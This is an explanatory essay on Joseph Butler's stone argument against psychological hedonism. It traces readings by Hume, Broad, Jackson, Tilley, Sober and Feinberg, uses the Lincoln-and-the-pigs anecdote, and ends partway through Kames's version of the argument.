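# Butler's objection that pleasure presupposes desire for things other than pleasure

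## The view that Butler was arguing against

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. It is a claim about what motivates people, not about how they ought to live. The best-known argument against it comes from Joseph Butler (1692–1752), an Anglican clergyman and moral philosopher. He held that much of our enjoyment comes from getting things we already wanted, so we must want things besides enjoyment.

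Butler preached at the Rolls Chapel, which was connected with the London equity courts, until 1726. That year he published a selection of his sermons as *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*. A second edition followed in 1729, with corrections and a new preface that gives an overview of the whole. He later became Bishop of Bristol and then of Durham. The argument about pleasure takes up a few lines of the eleventh sermon, on the love of one's neighbour, and the preface previews it briefly. Both passages are hard to read. In the preface Butler conceded that some of the sermons were "very abstruse and difficult", but he declined to apologise for it.

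Butler thought it had become fashionable to profess selfishness. In the sermon, he complained that people of his day claimed a greater regard for their own interest than earlier generations had, and that those "who are said to know the world" met any mention of a generous action with scorn. He saw a line of writers behind this fashion, and his preface refers to the Epicureans of antiquity, Thomas Hobbes, and the French aphorist François de La Rochefoucauld, who wrote the *Maximes Morales*. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds Bernard Mandeville, whom people in the eighteenth century also counted among the "selfish" theorists.

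Butler objected that his opponents explained ordinary motives away. In Cicero's *De Finibus*, the Epicurean spokesman Torquatus explains the desire for praise and the desire to be loved as a desire for safety. La Rochefoucauld traced curiosity to interest or pride. Hobbes treated pity as a kind of fear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Butler replied that we pity our friends more than anyone, so if pity were fear, our friends would be the people who frightened us most.

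It is less clear how far any of these writers held a worked-out theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* quotes Hobbes's statement in *Leviathan* (1651) that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good". That is fairly plain, but a man's own good might include more than his pleasure. Jeremy Bentham made the classic statement about pleasure in particular half a century after Butler's sermons, when he wrote that mankind is governed by "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". Hobbes and Bentham are arguably the only major figures who endorsed such a view outright, and neither gave much argument for it. Butler was attacking a habit of explanation at least as much as a doctrine, and later philosophers have had to spell out the doctrine.

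### What we want for its own sake

A woman with a toothache wants a dentist's appointment only because she believes the dentist will stop the pain. Her desire for the appointment is a derived desire, a desire for something only because one believes it will lead to something else one wants. Her desire for the pain to stop is an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. If she learned that the dentist couldn't help, she would lose interest in the appointment but still want the pain to stop. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, likewise identifies intrinsic desires, which he calls "ultimate", as those that would persist even if the person no longer believed that satisfying them would help to satisfy any others.

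Both sides agree that people want dental appointments and want their friends to be well. They disagree about which things people want for their own sake.

Psychological hedonists hold that a person's ultimate desires are always for their own pleasure or relief from pain. Psychological egoism is a wider view, on which all of a person's ultimate desires are for their own benefit, of any kind. Someone who wants power for its own sake, and would want it even if it brought no enjoyment, is a counterexample to hedonism but not to egoism. Someone who wants an enemy's ruin for its own sake is a counterexample to both.

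Refuting egoism would not show that anyone is ever altruistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Bernard Williams, in which a madman wants, for no further reason, a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral. If such a desire is possible, then not all ultimate desires are for one's own benefit, but the madman's desire is not altruistic. Writers on Butler often conflate egoism and hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism*, for instance, states his objection in terms of a person's "welfare". Hedonism is the closer target, because Butler's own sentence is about pleasure.

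### Two forms of hedonism

Hedonism comes in two forms, and Butler's argument is stronger against one than the other. Tilley (2018) distinguishes them in *Butler's Stone* with the example of a new watch.

Intrinsic hedonism is the view that we desire many things, but only pleasure for its own sake. An intrinsic hedonist accepts that a man who wants a new watch really does want the watch, and thinks he wants it because he believes that having it will bring him pleasure. Reductive hedonism is the view that every desire is a desire for pleasure, even when it seems to be for something else. For the reductive hedonist, "I want a new watch" is imprecise. Strictly speaking, the man wants the pleasure he connects with owning a new watch, and he has no further desire for the watch itself.

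The reductive form is much easier to refute. A single desire that is simply for a watch would refute it, even if the man had that desire only because he expected the watch to please him. An intrinsic hedonist could accept this case, since he thinks people want other things as a means to pleasure. Refuting his view requires a desire for something other than pleasure that does not rest on any expectation of pleasure.

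On this view, people are moved by the pleasure they expect, whether or not it arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives the case of a person who steps under a shower that he expects to be pleasantly warm and finds it scalding. He got pain, but the prospect of pleasure may still have moved him. So hedonists can account for people who pursue pleasure and fail to get it.

Most readers have assumed that Butler was arguing against the intrinsic form. Tilley reports that a minority, including H. M. Zellner and Peter Nilsson, think he meant the reductive one, and they have some textual support. In the preface Butler complains of a "strange affectation in many people of explaining away all particular affections", which sounds like a complaint about people who deny that we desire anything but pleasure. Hobbes and La Rochefoucauld also sometimes used words that suggest the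 reductive view. But it is hard to find anyone who has clearly endorsed reductive hedonism in print, and Tilley thinks it has little plausibility. Butler never distinguished the two forms, so his text may not settle which one he meant.

### Self-love and the particular passions

By self-love Butler meant the general desire for one's own happiness, not vanity or a disregard for other people, as a modern reader might assume. Self-love in this sense is "cool", meaning that it belongs to a creature that can reflect on its life and ask what would make that life go well. Its object is something internal, which Butler described as "our own happiness, enjoyment, satisfaction". Because he often used "enjoyment" and "satisfaction" interchangeably with "pleasure", philosophers can treat the claim that everything we do comes from self-love as a version of hedonism.

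A particular passion is a desire directed at some external thing. Butler's examples include hunger, revenge, pity, curiosity and ambition. The desire need not be strong, so a mild wish to know how a story ends would count. It is a particular passion because the person wants a definite thing, whether or not getting it would be good for him on the whole.

An "external thing" is any object of desire other than one's own pleasure or happiness, whether or not it is outside the body. Tilley points out that a desire to sleep therefore counts as a desire for an external thing. So does a desire to do someone a good turn, or a desire that another person be happy.

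Self-love and a passion can conflict. Butler's example is a man who knowingly "runs upon certain ruin" to take revenge on an enemy or to save a friend. Butler objected that attributing this to self-interest means calling an action interested when it is plainly against the agent's own interest. Self-love and a passion can also combine to motivate one action, and Butler allowed that people often cannot tell how much each contributed, even to their own actions. He thought this uncertainty gave no reason to doubt that the two motives are distinct.

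A person's passions are his own, and so is the pleasure of gratifying them, so some conclude that acting on them must be self-love. *Psychological Egoism* (Feinberg 1978) lists this among the common reasons for believing that everyone is selfish, along with the claims that getting what we want usually pleases us, that we often deceive ourselves about our motives, and that children learn to behave well through reward and punishment. Butler anticipated the argument from ownership. He replied that if we call every passion self-love, then every possible action comes from self-love by definition, and we will need new words for the difference between a man who coolly calculates his own advantage and a man who ruins himself for a friend. Feinberg similarly says that whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, not on whose motive it is.

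Butler was defending the existence of a whole class of desires, the particular passions, which includes benevolence. He put the desire for another person's good on the same footing as the desire for fame or for an enemy's harm, and held that if any of them is disinterested, they all are. He did not consider self-love a vice, and wished people had more of it, because they "daily, hourly, sacrifice the greatest known interest" to some passing fancy or hatred.

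### Satisfaction and pleasure

Suppose a man wants his sister's ship to reach port. It docks safely on Tuesday, which fulfils his desire because what he wanted has happened, but he does not know it yet and feels nothing. On Friday a letter arrives with the news, and he is glad. His gladness is satisfaction, the pleasant feeling of having got what one wanted. That evening he takes a hot bath, and the warmth on his skin gives him sensory pleasure, which is the pleasantness of a sensation such as warmth or a sweet taste.

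"Satisfaction" can mean either the fulfilment of a desire or the feeling that may follow, and a bad argument can confuse the two. Everyone who acts on a desire is trying to satisfy it, in the sense of bringing about what he wants, but it does not follow that he is trying to get a feeling of satisfaction for himself. Fulfilment does not guarantee the feeling. Feinberg remarks that people who get what they wanted often find only "the bitter taste of ashes".

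Butler mostly distinguished the fulfilment of a desire from the enjoyment it brings. In the eleventh sermon, he held that the gratification of a passion consists in having its object, and that this gratification then "gives delight", so the delight is something further. But a few pages later he wrote that happiness *consists in* the gratification of our passions, as if fulfilment and enjoyment were the same.

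Feinberg also distinguished sensory pleasure, which he called pleasure1, from satisfaction, which he called pleasure2, and his own attack on hedonism relies on the difference. Satisfaction, by definition, requires a prior desire. The pleasure of the bath does not seem to, since warm water can be a pleasant surprise. On Chris Heathwood's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, even sensory pleasure involves desire, because a sensation is a pleasure only if the person wants to be having it while he has it. But that desire arises along with the sensation and is directed at it, whereas the man in the story wanted the ship to arrive long before it did.

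### Pleasure and reward

Pleasure might also shape what people aim at without being the aim. Garson calls this idea reinforcement hedonism. On this view, a person's ultimate desires can be for anything, including other people's welfare, but they last only because the person gets pleasure from satisfying them or from imagining them satisfied. A mother might want her child to thrive for the child's own sake, but the view implies that she would gradually stop wanting this if the desire never brought her any pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism is about what keeps a desire going, whereas ordinary hedonism is about what the desire is for, and someone could accept either one and reject the other.

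Trainers of AI systems use something that resembles pleasure in this reinforcing role. In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the "agent") learns by trial and error. It acts, and a scoring procedure gives its behaviour a number, the reward. A program learning a video game might receive one point for every level it finishes. Training uses the rewards to adjust the agent's policy, the learned rule that determines what it does in each situation, so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. This process doesn't require the agent to feel anything, to want reward or even to represent that reward exists. In the simplest arrangement, the trainer writes the scoring rule in advance, and a finished level earns its point whatever the agent was trying to do. Butler believed that pleasure works differently, since what pleases a person depends on what that person already wants. The question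 about AI systems is whether an agent's reward can depend in the same way on goals the agent already has.

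## Butler's own example of hunger, food and the stone

Butler argued that hunger is a desire for food and revenge a desire for an enemy's harm, not desires for the pleasure of getting these things. His argument, which philosophers now call the stone argument, is one sentence in the sixth paragraph of the eleventh sermon. He claimed that the pleasure we get from a thing depends on a "prior suitableness" between the thing and a passion we already have. If we had no appetite for one thing more than another, he argued, we could get no enjoyment "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone".

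Suppose a hungry woman eats a piece of bread. The bread pleases her, but swallowing a pebble of the same size would not have. Butler's explanation is that she already had an appetite for food and none for pebbles. Without her appetite for food, he thought, the bread would have pleased her no more than the pebble. So she must have wanted the bread before it could please her, and Butler concluded that she wanted the bread itself.

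Butler previewed the argument in paragraphs 35 to 37 of the preface, where he wrote that we delight in things "because we have particular affections towards them", not because we love ourselves. Without those affections, he added, self-love would have nothing to pursue.

Butler made one exception, the avoidance of pain. The Epicureans held that the absence of pain was the highest happiness, and Butler allowed that they could consistently deny that people have any particular passions. This is a large exception, since psychological hedonism is a view about pain as well as pleasure. A cook who touches a hot pan can feel pain without having wanted anything beforehand. In *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism*, Stewart (1992) reports J. L. Mackie's question of why pleasure should depend on a prior passion if pain does not. The comparison with the stone does not settle this. Bread and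 stones differ in taste as well as in whether anyone has an appetite for them, so taste might account for some of the difference in pleasure.

### The argument in steps

Applied to the woman and her bread, the argument has four steps:

1. Eating the bread pleased her, and swallowing a pebble would not have.
2. The bread pleased her because, and only because, she had an appetite for food and got some.
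3. So she had the appetite before she had the pleasure.
4. So her appetite was for food, and not for the pleasure of eating it.

Tilley states the argument more generally. Its premise, which he calls Butler's premise, is that the pleasure we get from some external things occurs because we fulfil a prior desire for them, and could not occur otherwise. The conclusion is that we sometimes desire external things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure they bring. Tilley uses "desire" where Butler wrote of appetites, passions or affections.

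Butler's premise is that the pleasure requires a prior desire and that fulfilling the desire explains the pleasure. One of these claims could be true without the other. The woman could not have enjoyed her bread unless she was breathing, but her breathing does not explain her enjoyment. Read strictly, the sentence in the sermon contains only the first claim. Tilley finds the second in the preface, where Butler used the word "because", and in a later summary in the sermon, where Butler traced happiness to the gratification of our passions alone.

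The weak point is the inference to step 4. Steps 2 and 3 concern what made the bread pleasant and whether the hunger or the pleasure came first, but step 4 concerns what the hunger was for. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that she might have wanted the bread only because she expected to enjoy it, even if the enjoyment came later.

### Some external things, or all of them

Butler's sentence is about "all particular appetites and passions", and he seems to have thought that all positive enjoyment depends on them. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, read him that way. John Stuart Mill thought it obvious that we desire things only so far as we find them pleasant, and in his *Methods of Ethics* (1874) Sidgwick found it curious that Butler treated the exact opposite as a necessary truth. Sidgwick was thinking of a line in Butler's preface, where Butler wrote that the very idea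 of happiness consists in an appetite's enjoying its object.

If that line is a definition, no experience could count against it, but it would explain how Butler used the word "happiness" and not what moves people to act. Sidgwick took it as a substantive claim and complained that Butler had overstated his case. Tilley agrees that a claim about all external things would be false, because a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please someone who had not wanted it. C. D. Broad, a twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher, gave the smell of violets as an example of a sensation that is pleasant in itself.

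Tilley writes "some external things" so that unexpected pleasures, such as a breeze or a sunset, do not refute Butler's premise. This charitable reading barely weakens Butler's case against hedonism, which is a claim about every intrinsic desire and would fail if there were a single exception. Stewart doubts that unexpected pleasures matter here at all. The dispute is about motivation, and a walker surprised by a breeze did not set out to get it.

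However, the weaker premise does not support the conclusion Butler wanted about all the passions, and benevolence in particular. It concerns only some external things and does not specify which. A reader could accept the argument for hunger and still think that people help their neighbours for the pleasure of it. Butler would need a further reason to treat hunger and benevolence alike.

### Jackson's reading

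Jackson (1943), in *Bishop Butler's Refutation of Psychological Hedonism*, thought that Sidgwick had gone wrong over one word. Sidgwick took for granted that by "affection" Butler meant desire. Jackson thought that he meant something broader, and he reconstructed the argument accordingly. In Stewart's summary it goes:

1. Whatever pleases us must be an object of affection.
2. Something distinct from pleasure pleases us.
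3. So something distinct from pleasure is an object of affection.

Butler never stated step 2, but it is hard to deny, since bread pleases people and is not itself a pleasure. The reasoning is also valid without assuming that the appetite came before the pleasure.

On Jackson's account, an affection can appear as either desire or pleasure, depending partly on how confident the person is of getting its object. His example is a man who hopes a friend will get an appointment. While the man is in doubt, he desires this. Once he is fully confident that it will happen tomorrow, he no longer desires it and is simply pleased at the prospect. If he is fairly confident, he may feel both desire and pleasure, each less intensely. Jackson thought the same of a man who is sure he will be eating his breakfast within ten minutes, unless the man desires to eat it *now*.

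Understood this way, Butler's "all" may not be an overstatement. A walker who had no desire to see a sunset might still have a standing affection for such sights, which shows itself as pleasure when one appears. Jonathan Bennett's glossary to the modernised edition of *Five Sermons* (2010) gives some support for a broad reading, because it explains "affection" as covering what a person likes as well as what he hungers for.

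A hedonist could accept Jackson's conclusion. If an affection for sunsets need be no more than a disposition to enjoy them, the conclusion is only that we are disposed to enjoy things other than pleasure, which no hedonist denies. Butler would have to add that when an affection shows itself as desire, we desire the same thing that pleases us. That seems true of the friend's appointment, where the man is pleased that his friend got the post and had wanted him to get it. But Butler and the hedonist disagree about whether he wanted it for its own sake. Tilley's version, which most interpreters would find familiar, drops "all" and keeps a premise about desire.

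### Hume on hunger and fame

David Hume restated the argument in *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Stewart remarks that Hume did not give Butler due credit, but Hume was clearer than Butler about the order of events. Hunger comes first and moves a person directly to eat. Eating then gives pleasure. Once the person knows that pleasure, it can become the object of another desire, which Hume called "secondary and interested".

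A man on his way to dinner may have two desires, hunger and a desire to enjoy his meal. On Hume's account, the second could arise only because hunger had already made eating enjoyable.

Broad described the same development in *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930), which has a long chapter on Butler. Babies eat only because they are hungry. Adults have learned that it is pleasant to satisfy hunger, and that certain foods and wines taste good. Self-love may then lead them to exercise a great deal to work up an appetite, and to choose a restaurant for its cooking. Hume and Broad can therefore accept that people sometimes eat for pleasure, though they deny that eating could have started that way.

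Hume applied the pattern to what he called mental passions. A man with no vanity takes no delight in praise, a man with no ambition does not enjoy power, and a man who is not angry with an adversary does not care whether the adversary is punished. In each case, Hume thought, nature must give us the passion before we can pursue its object as part of our own happiness. He suggested that benevolence might work the same way. We might want a friend to be happy because we are made that way. Her happiness would then become part of our own good, and we would pursue it out of both benevolence and concern for our own happiness.

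Hume was more cautious than Butler about how much pleasure depends on prior desire. He wrote that without any appetite that came before self-love, we would feel "few and slender" pains or pleasures, which implies that we could still feel some without such an appetite.

Hume used the example of hunger to answer the argument that the selfish theory is preferable because it explains everything by one motive. He replied that everyone already accepts bodily appetites that come before any enjoyment. A benevolence that works in the same way fits what we know of the rest of human nature, while the selfish theory has to derive friendship from elaborate calculations of interest. He admitted that in physics the less obvious explanation often turns out to be right. For the passions, he thought we should presume that the more obvious explanation is right, because reasoning too subtle for a person to notice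 is too weak to move him. He compared the idea that such reasoning could move someone to the idea that the tiny wheels and springs of a watch could drive a loaded wagon. He also asked what interest a mother could have in view if she ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from nursing.

This argument is not a proof, and Hume claimed only a strong presumption. It gives a reason to treat hunger and benevolence alike, which Butler's premise on the charitable reading does not. But it assumes that the case of hunger is settled, and a hedonist might say that the diner wants food because he expects to enjoy it or to stop feeling uncomfortable. The hedonist's explanation of benevolence can also be simple, since the thought "I'll feel better when she's well" could easily move someone. Stewart gives the same kind of reply about esteem, saying that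 an egoist can claim we ultimately want the pleasure of knowing that others think well of us.

A referee for Tilley's paper suggested reading Butler as offering an inference to the best explanation. On that reading, Butler argued that hedonism poorly explains why some things please us more than others. Tilley thinks the idea merits research but does not pursue it.

### Broad's four distinctions

Broad thought it easy to see that the passions differ from self-love. He thought the opposing view needed explaining and, following Butler, attributed it to two confusions.

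The argument from ownership rests on confusing owning an impulse with being its object. A second confusion is between the satisfaction a person gets and the aim he had. A man who acts successfully on pity feels satisfied, as he would if he had acted on malice or greed. But pity aims to make someone else better off, and malice aims to make someone else miserable.

Broad then corrected Butler for writing as if the object of hunger were food. A butcher on his way to market is also concerned with food, but he may not be hungry, and his aim is to buy it cheaply and sell it at a high price. Broad thought that the object of hunger is *to eat* food, and more generally that the object of an impulse is always to change or preserve some state of a thing or person.

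He distinguished this object from what triggers the impulse, the side effects of acting on it, and the feeling of satisfaction. These four things are as follows for hunger and pity.

| | Hunger | Pity |
|---|---|---|
| Exciting cause | Lack of food, usually with certain bodily sensations | The sight of another person in distress, especially a friend or relation |
| Object | To eat food | To relieve the distress |
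| Collateral effects | Sensations of taste, pleasant or unpleasant | The sufferer's gratitude, among other things |
| Satisfaction | A pleasant feeling as the person eats | A pleasant feeling as the person manages to help |

Eating can give pleasure through the taste and through the satisfaction of hunger, and Broad counts neither pleasure as the object of hunger. One pleasure can occur without the other, as when a shipwrecked sailor eats putrid meat and enjoys satisfying his hunger but hates the taste. Butler's sentence about food and the stone refers to "enjoyment or delight" and does not distinguish the two. His argument is much more plausible for the pleasure of satisfying hunger, because nobody can enjoy satisfying a hunger he does not have.

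The table also helps explain Butler's odd-sounding claim that hunger is as disinterested as pity. Hunger does not aim at the hungry person's greatest happiness. People think of it as selfish because it aims at something that happens to him, and most of its side effects fall on him too. But a dieter, for example, may raid the larder at midnight knowing that he will regret it.

Jackson wrote that only prolonged study had convinced him that much of what Broad "so lucidly says requires to be unsaid". Many of his criticisms were about benevolence, but he also denied that hunger is an impulse or that its object is an aim. He thought hunger was a state of desire, since a hungry patient in a dentist's chair wants food without yet trying to get any. This distinction doesn't seem to matter much for the dispute with the hedonist, who can ask why someone desires food just as well as why he aims at it.

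An intrinsic hedonist could accept every entry in the table but would add that the woman wants to eat only because she expects a pleasant taste or the pleasure of satisfying her hunger. Broad's distinctions show that the object of a desire differs from the pleasure of fulfilling it, but they do not settle whether she wants that object for its own sake.

### Whether the argument refutes reductive hedonism

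Reductive hedonists could not accept the table, because they think no desire has eating as its object. If Butler was arguing against reductive hedonists, Sober's objection does not apply, since it concerns only why people want bread.

Tilley reports that H. M. Zellner thinks the argument succeeds against this form of hedonism. Nilsson (2013), in *Butler's Stone and Ultimate Psychological Hedonism*, agrees but thinks it fails against the intrinsic form.

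Tilley thinks that it begs the question. Butler's premise refers to a "desire for the external thing", and the two sides understand those words differently. A reductive hedonist treats "she wanted bread" as loose talk, just as he does "I want a new watch". The premise can therefore mean one of two things:

- The bread pleased her because she fulfilled a prior desire to have bread.
- The bread pleased her because she fulfilled a prior desire for the pleasure she connects with having bread.

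If Butler means that she desired to have bread, his conclusion follows, but the reductive hedonist will reject the premise because it already assumes a desire for something other than pleasure. If he means that she desired the pleasure of bread, the reductive hedonist can accept the premise, but the conclusion no longer follows. Tilley adds that the result is the same for someone who believes that our only desire is for pleasure in general.

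Nilsson nearly concedes the point. He admits in a note that one premise of his own version of the argument already contains the conclusion, but he defends the argument as a reminder because he thinks the premise is more evident than the conclusion. Tilley similarly allows that the argument could stop most people from becoming reductive hedonists, because they take "desire for bread" in the ordinary way, though it would not convert someone who already was one.

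The reductive hedonist's rereading, however, has difficulty with the man who learns by letter that his sister's ship has docked. We would ordinarily say that he is glad because he wanted the ship to dock and it did. On the reductive view, he wanted the gladness that he connected with its docking. But he fulfils that desire only by being glad, so fulfilling it cannot be what makes him glad. The woman's case is easier, since she might have wanted the pleasant taste of the bread and then felt a further satisfaction at having got it. The man does not seem to have any such earlier pleasure.

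So a reductive hedonist would probably do better to reject Butler's premise than to reinterpret it. He would then have to say that gladness like this man's never comes from fulfilling a desire. Tilley is right that the stone argument would not work against someone prepared to say this, but it is a strange claim to make about a man who has been waiting all week for news.

Reductive hedonism seems to appear often in writing, though hardly anyone has defended it, and Jackson's remark about language may explain why. We often say that a person desires something when he is only pursuing it as a means. Jackson suggested that, strictly speaking, the person desires only the end. An intrinsic hedonist who adopted this stricter usage would say that we desire nothing but pleasure, and would sound just like a reductive hedonist. Some of the passages that readers have taken as reductive hedonism could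 be intrinsic hedonism stated this way.

Nilsson also thinks the case against the reductive form can be a step toward a case against the intrinsic one. He considers employees who want their boss to be happy. Her happiness will give them satisfaction because they want it, but they also stand to gain from it in ways that do not depend on their wanting it. He argues that hedonism has more difficulty explaining why anyone would want another person's happiness without expecting any such independent benefit. Stewart, by contrast, regards philosophical attempts to disprove hedonism as misguided.

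### Whether pleasure at getting what we want is evidence for hedonism

Many people find hedonism plausible because getting what we want usually feels good. The crudest form of the reasoning is that successful action always brings pleasure, so pleasure must have been its purpose. William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, replied in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) with a comparison to steamships. An ocean liner cannot cross the Atlantic without burning coal, and a ship may occasionally put to sea to test its coal, but nobody thinks ships sail only to burn it.

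A ship may sail to test its coal, just as a diner may go out for the pleasure of eating, but such cases do not show that every case is like them. James's comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers a purpose from the fact that two things regularly go together, though it does not show what people's purposes actually are. We can ask a liner's owners why it is sailing, but the hedonist will say that people are often wrong about what they ultimately want.

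Tilley often hears a more careful version of this reasoning in conversation. It claims that we *normally* get pleasure when we fulfil a desire for an external thing, and that the best explanation is that pleasure is the only thing we want for its own sake. On this account, we come to want other things only when we expect them to please us, and we are usually right about what will. This version is harder to dismiss than the crude one because it claims only that hedonism explains the pattern better than anything else, not that hedonism follows logically from it.

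Tilley argues that Butler's premise blocks this inference. Suppose a woman wants the roses outside her window to flower, and is glad when they do. If Butler is right about cases like this, she is glad because she wanted them to flower and they did. This explanation holds whether she wanted the flowers for their own sake or because she expected to enjoy them. Her ultimate motive is a cause of her gladness in a broad sense, but Tilley points out that the Big Bang is too, and nobody would cite either to explain why she was glad.

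He offers a mixed explanation in place of the hedonist's. Sometimes we get pleasure from a thing because we wanted pleasure and correctly believed that the thing could provide it. In most other cases, we get pleasure from the thing because we already wanted it. If so, people whose intrinsic desires were mostly for things other than pleasure would also tend to be pleased when they got what they wanted, so the fact that we are usually pleased does not favour hedonism.

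All of this depends on Butler's premise, which Tilley considers plausible but does not defend. He notes that many people, including a great many philosophers, accept it when they read Butler's argument. Anyone who accepts it cannot consistently accept the inference to hedonism. This removes a reason for believing hedonism but does not show that hedonism is false, since the woman at the window may still have wanted her roses to flower only because she thought she would enjoy them.

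## Lincoln and the pleasure of rescuing the pigs

Of the passions, Butler most wanted to defend benevolence. Philosophers often discuss it through a story about Abraham Lincoln, which Feinberg retells while warning that it may be apocryphal. Lincoln was riding in a coach and arguing that selfishness lies behind every good deed, but his fellow passenger disagreed. As they crossed a bridge, they saw a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets were in the mud and might drown. Lincoln asked the driver to stop, ran back, and lifted the piglets onto the bank. His companion asked where selfishness came into that. Lincoln replied that the rescue was "the very essence of selfishness", since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying over her pigs.

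Feinberg accepts that the rescue gave Lincoln peace of mind, but thinks this counts against Lincoln's theory. If Lincoln had cared only about his own peace of mind, and "not a whit" about the animals, it would be hard to explain why helping them gave him any. Hedonists often treat the pleasure of helping as a sign of a selfish motive, but Feinberg thinks that in some special cases it is close to conclusive proof of an unselfish one, because the helper could not have had the pleasure without first wanting something else.

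His argument has the same shape as Butler's argument about food:

1. Rescuing the pigs gave Lincoln peace of mind.
2. It could not have done so unless he already wanted the pigs to be safe.
3. So he wanted something other than his own peace of mind.
4. So he wanted the pigs to be safe for its own sake, and not as a means to peace of mind.

The argument is about satisfaction, which by definition requires a prior desire, so pleasant surprises such as a cool breeze are not counterexamples.

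Feinberg's only evidence for step 2 is his remark that people who don't desire another's good do not generally enjoy doing good. Psychologists have since tested something close to it. C. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, studied whether empathy leads people to help others for the others' sake. By empathy he meant feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need, rather than one's own distress. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) describes a 1988 experiment in which participants expected a chance to save another person from electric shocks without sacrificing anything themselves. Half of them then learned that, by chance, they would not get to help. Within each half, some learned that the other person was still due to receive the shocks, and others that the threat had been removed by chance.

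Among participants who felt strong empathy, mood improved more in the three conditions where the person escaped the shocks than in the one where the person did not. Losing the chance to be the rescuer made no difference. Participants who felt little empathy did not show this pattern. Batson and Weeks (1996), in *Mood Effects of Unsuccessful Helping*, studied what happens when help fails. When the failure was fully justified, low-empathy participants felt little worse, but high-empathy participants still felt worse, as the empathy-altruism hypothesis predicted.

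These experiments provide some evidence for step 2, because people who felt for the victim were pleased when the victim was safe, and people who did not were much less affected. But the experiments do not support step 4, because someone who wanted the victim to be safe only in order to feel better would also feel better once the victim was safe.

### Sober's objection

Sober (1992) points out that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism is a claim about why they want it. Even if people must want external things before they can get pleasure from them, nothing follows about why they want those things. On Feinberg's account, the events in the story go like this, with each arrow meaning "led to":

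desire that the pigs be safe → rescue → peace of mind

The hedonist can keep all of this and add something at the beginning:

desire for peace of mind, plus the belief that saving the pigs will bring it → derived desire that the pigs be safe → rescue → peace of mind

In both sequences Lincoln wants the pigs to be safe before he has any peace of mind, and he has peace of mind because he got what he wanted. The first three steps of Feinberg's argument are therefore true in both sequences, but the inference from step 3 to step 4 fails. Lincoln's peace of mind came after the rescue, so it cannot have caused his desire, but his *expectation* of peace of mind could have come first and caused it. As Tilley explains the objection, pleasure differs from the expectation of pleasure, and Butler's premise concerns only pleasure itself.

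Feinberg makes the inference look safer than it is by assuming that Lincoln either was indifferent to the pigs or cared about them for their own sake. The hedonist thinks he cared about them only as a means, as a woman with a toothache cares about her dental appointment. She is not indifferent to it, and would be upset if the dentist cancelled. Feinberg also writes that Lincoln claimed to be indifferent to the pigs, but in the anecdote he makes no such claim. He calls the sow "suffering" and says that leaving her would have bothered him.

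Feinberg might reply that this weakens his second step. He wrote that Lincoln must have had a prior concern for the pigs' welfare "for its own sake", not merely that he must have wanted them to be safe. With those words included, step 4 does follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar general repair, on which people who benefit from helping others always benefit because they ultimately desired something besides their own benefit. It objects first that this claim is too sweeping, since people do sometimes help while seeking a benefit for themselves. Feinberg largely avoids this objection, because he speaks of special cases and of "most cases". The second objection is that the repaired premise is about as controversial as the conclusion. A hedonist who denies that anyone ultimately wants another creature's welfare will deny that Lincoln's peace of mind depended on such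 a desire.

The premise that Feinberg's opponent can accept therefore doesn't establish Feinberg's conclusion, and the opponent has no reason to accept the premise that does. Feinberg could avoid this problem if fulfilling a merely derived desire never gave anyone satisfaction, because Lincoln's peace of mind would then have required an intrinsic desire. But that is a further claim, and Feinberg doesn't argue for it.

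The lecture handout *Altruism and hedonism* (2021) asks whether the hedonist's longer sequence is realistic. A person who is offered a cake usually just wants the cake, without first wanting a pleasant experience and wanting the cake for that reason. Wanting the experience first is rarer, though perhaps an LSD user wants a pleasant experience before he wants the drug. Lincoln also seems to have just wanted the pigs out of the mud. But the hedonist need not say that Lincoln thought about his peace of mind while the coach was climbing the hill, because people have standing desires that they rarely think about. The woman with a toothache can pick up the telephone without first thinking that she wants the pain to stop.

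The handout also has the hedonist reply that someone wants the cake now because he once tasted cake and enjoyed it. This explains how he came to want cake but leaves open whether he now wants it only for the pleasure, since a desire that began with pleasure might have continued without any thought of pleasure.

Sober objects to Butler's argument but not to its conclusion, as he does not accept hedonism either. *Unto Others* (1998), by Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, uses the example of parental care to argue that natural selection is unlikely to have made people hedonists. A purely hedonistic parent will look after a child only while she believes that doing so will please her more than anything else she could do. If she loses that belief, or it was never true, the child may suffer. A parent who also wants the child to be well for the child's own sake depends on fewer beliefs,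 so her care is more reliable. Similarly, a hedonistic Lincoln who misjudged what would settle his mind would have left the pigs where they were.

Sober and Wilson agree that Lincoln's pleasure is compatible with both sequences, and ask which of them evolution was more likely to produce. This is a different kind of argument from Butler's, and the Internet Encyclopedia notes that other philosophers dispute it.

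### Whether Lincoln could expect pleasure before he wanted the rescue

Henry Home, Lord Kames (1696–1782), a Scottish jurist and philosopher, gave an argument in 1751 that would answer Sober if it worked. Tilley, who found that scholars had overlooked it, thinks Kames was borrowing from Butler and trying to improve on him. Kames's opponents held that people do good deeds only for the "prospect of gratification". Kames replied that this prospect comes from the desire to do the deed, because a deed gratifies only someone who desired to do it. The desire must therefore come before the prospect. Kames concluded that the prospect "may be an additional motive" but can never be the only one.

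Sober's objection depends on separating pleasure from the expectation of pleasure, and Kames's argument concerns the expectation directly. Applied to Lincoln, it says that:

1. Saving the pigs can please Lincoln only if he already wants to save them.
2. So until he wants to save them, he has no prospect of pleasure from it.
3. So the prospect of pleasure cannot be what made him want to save them.

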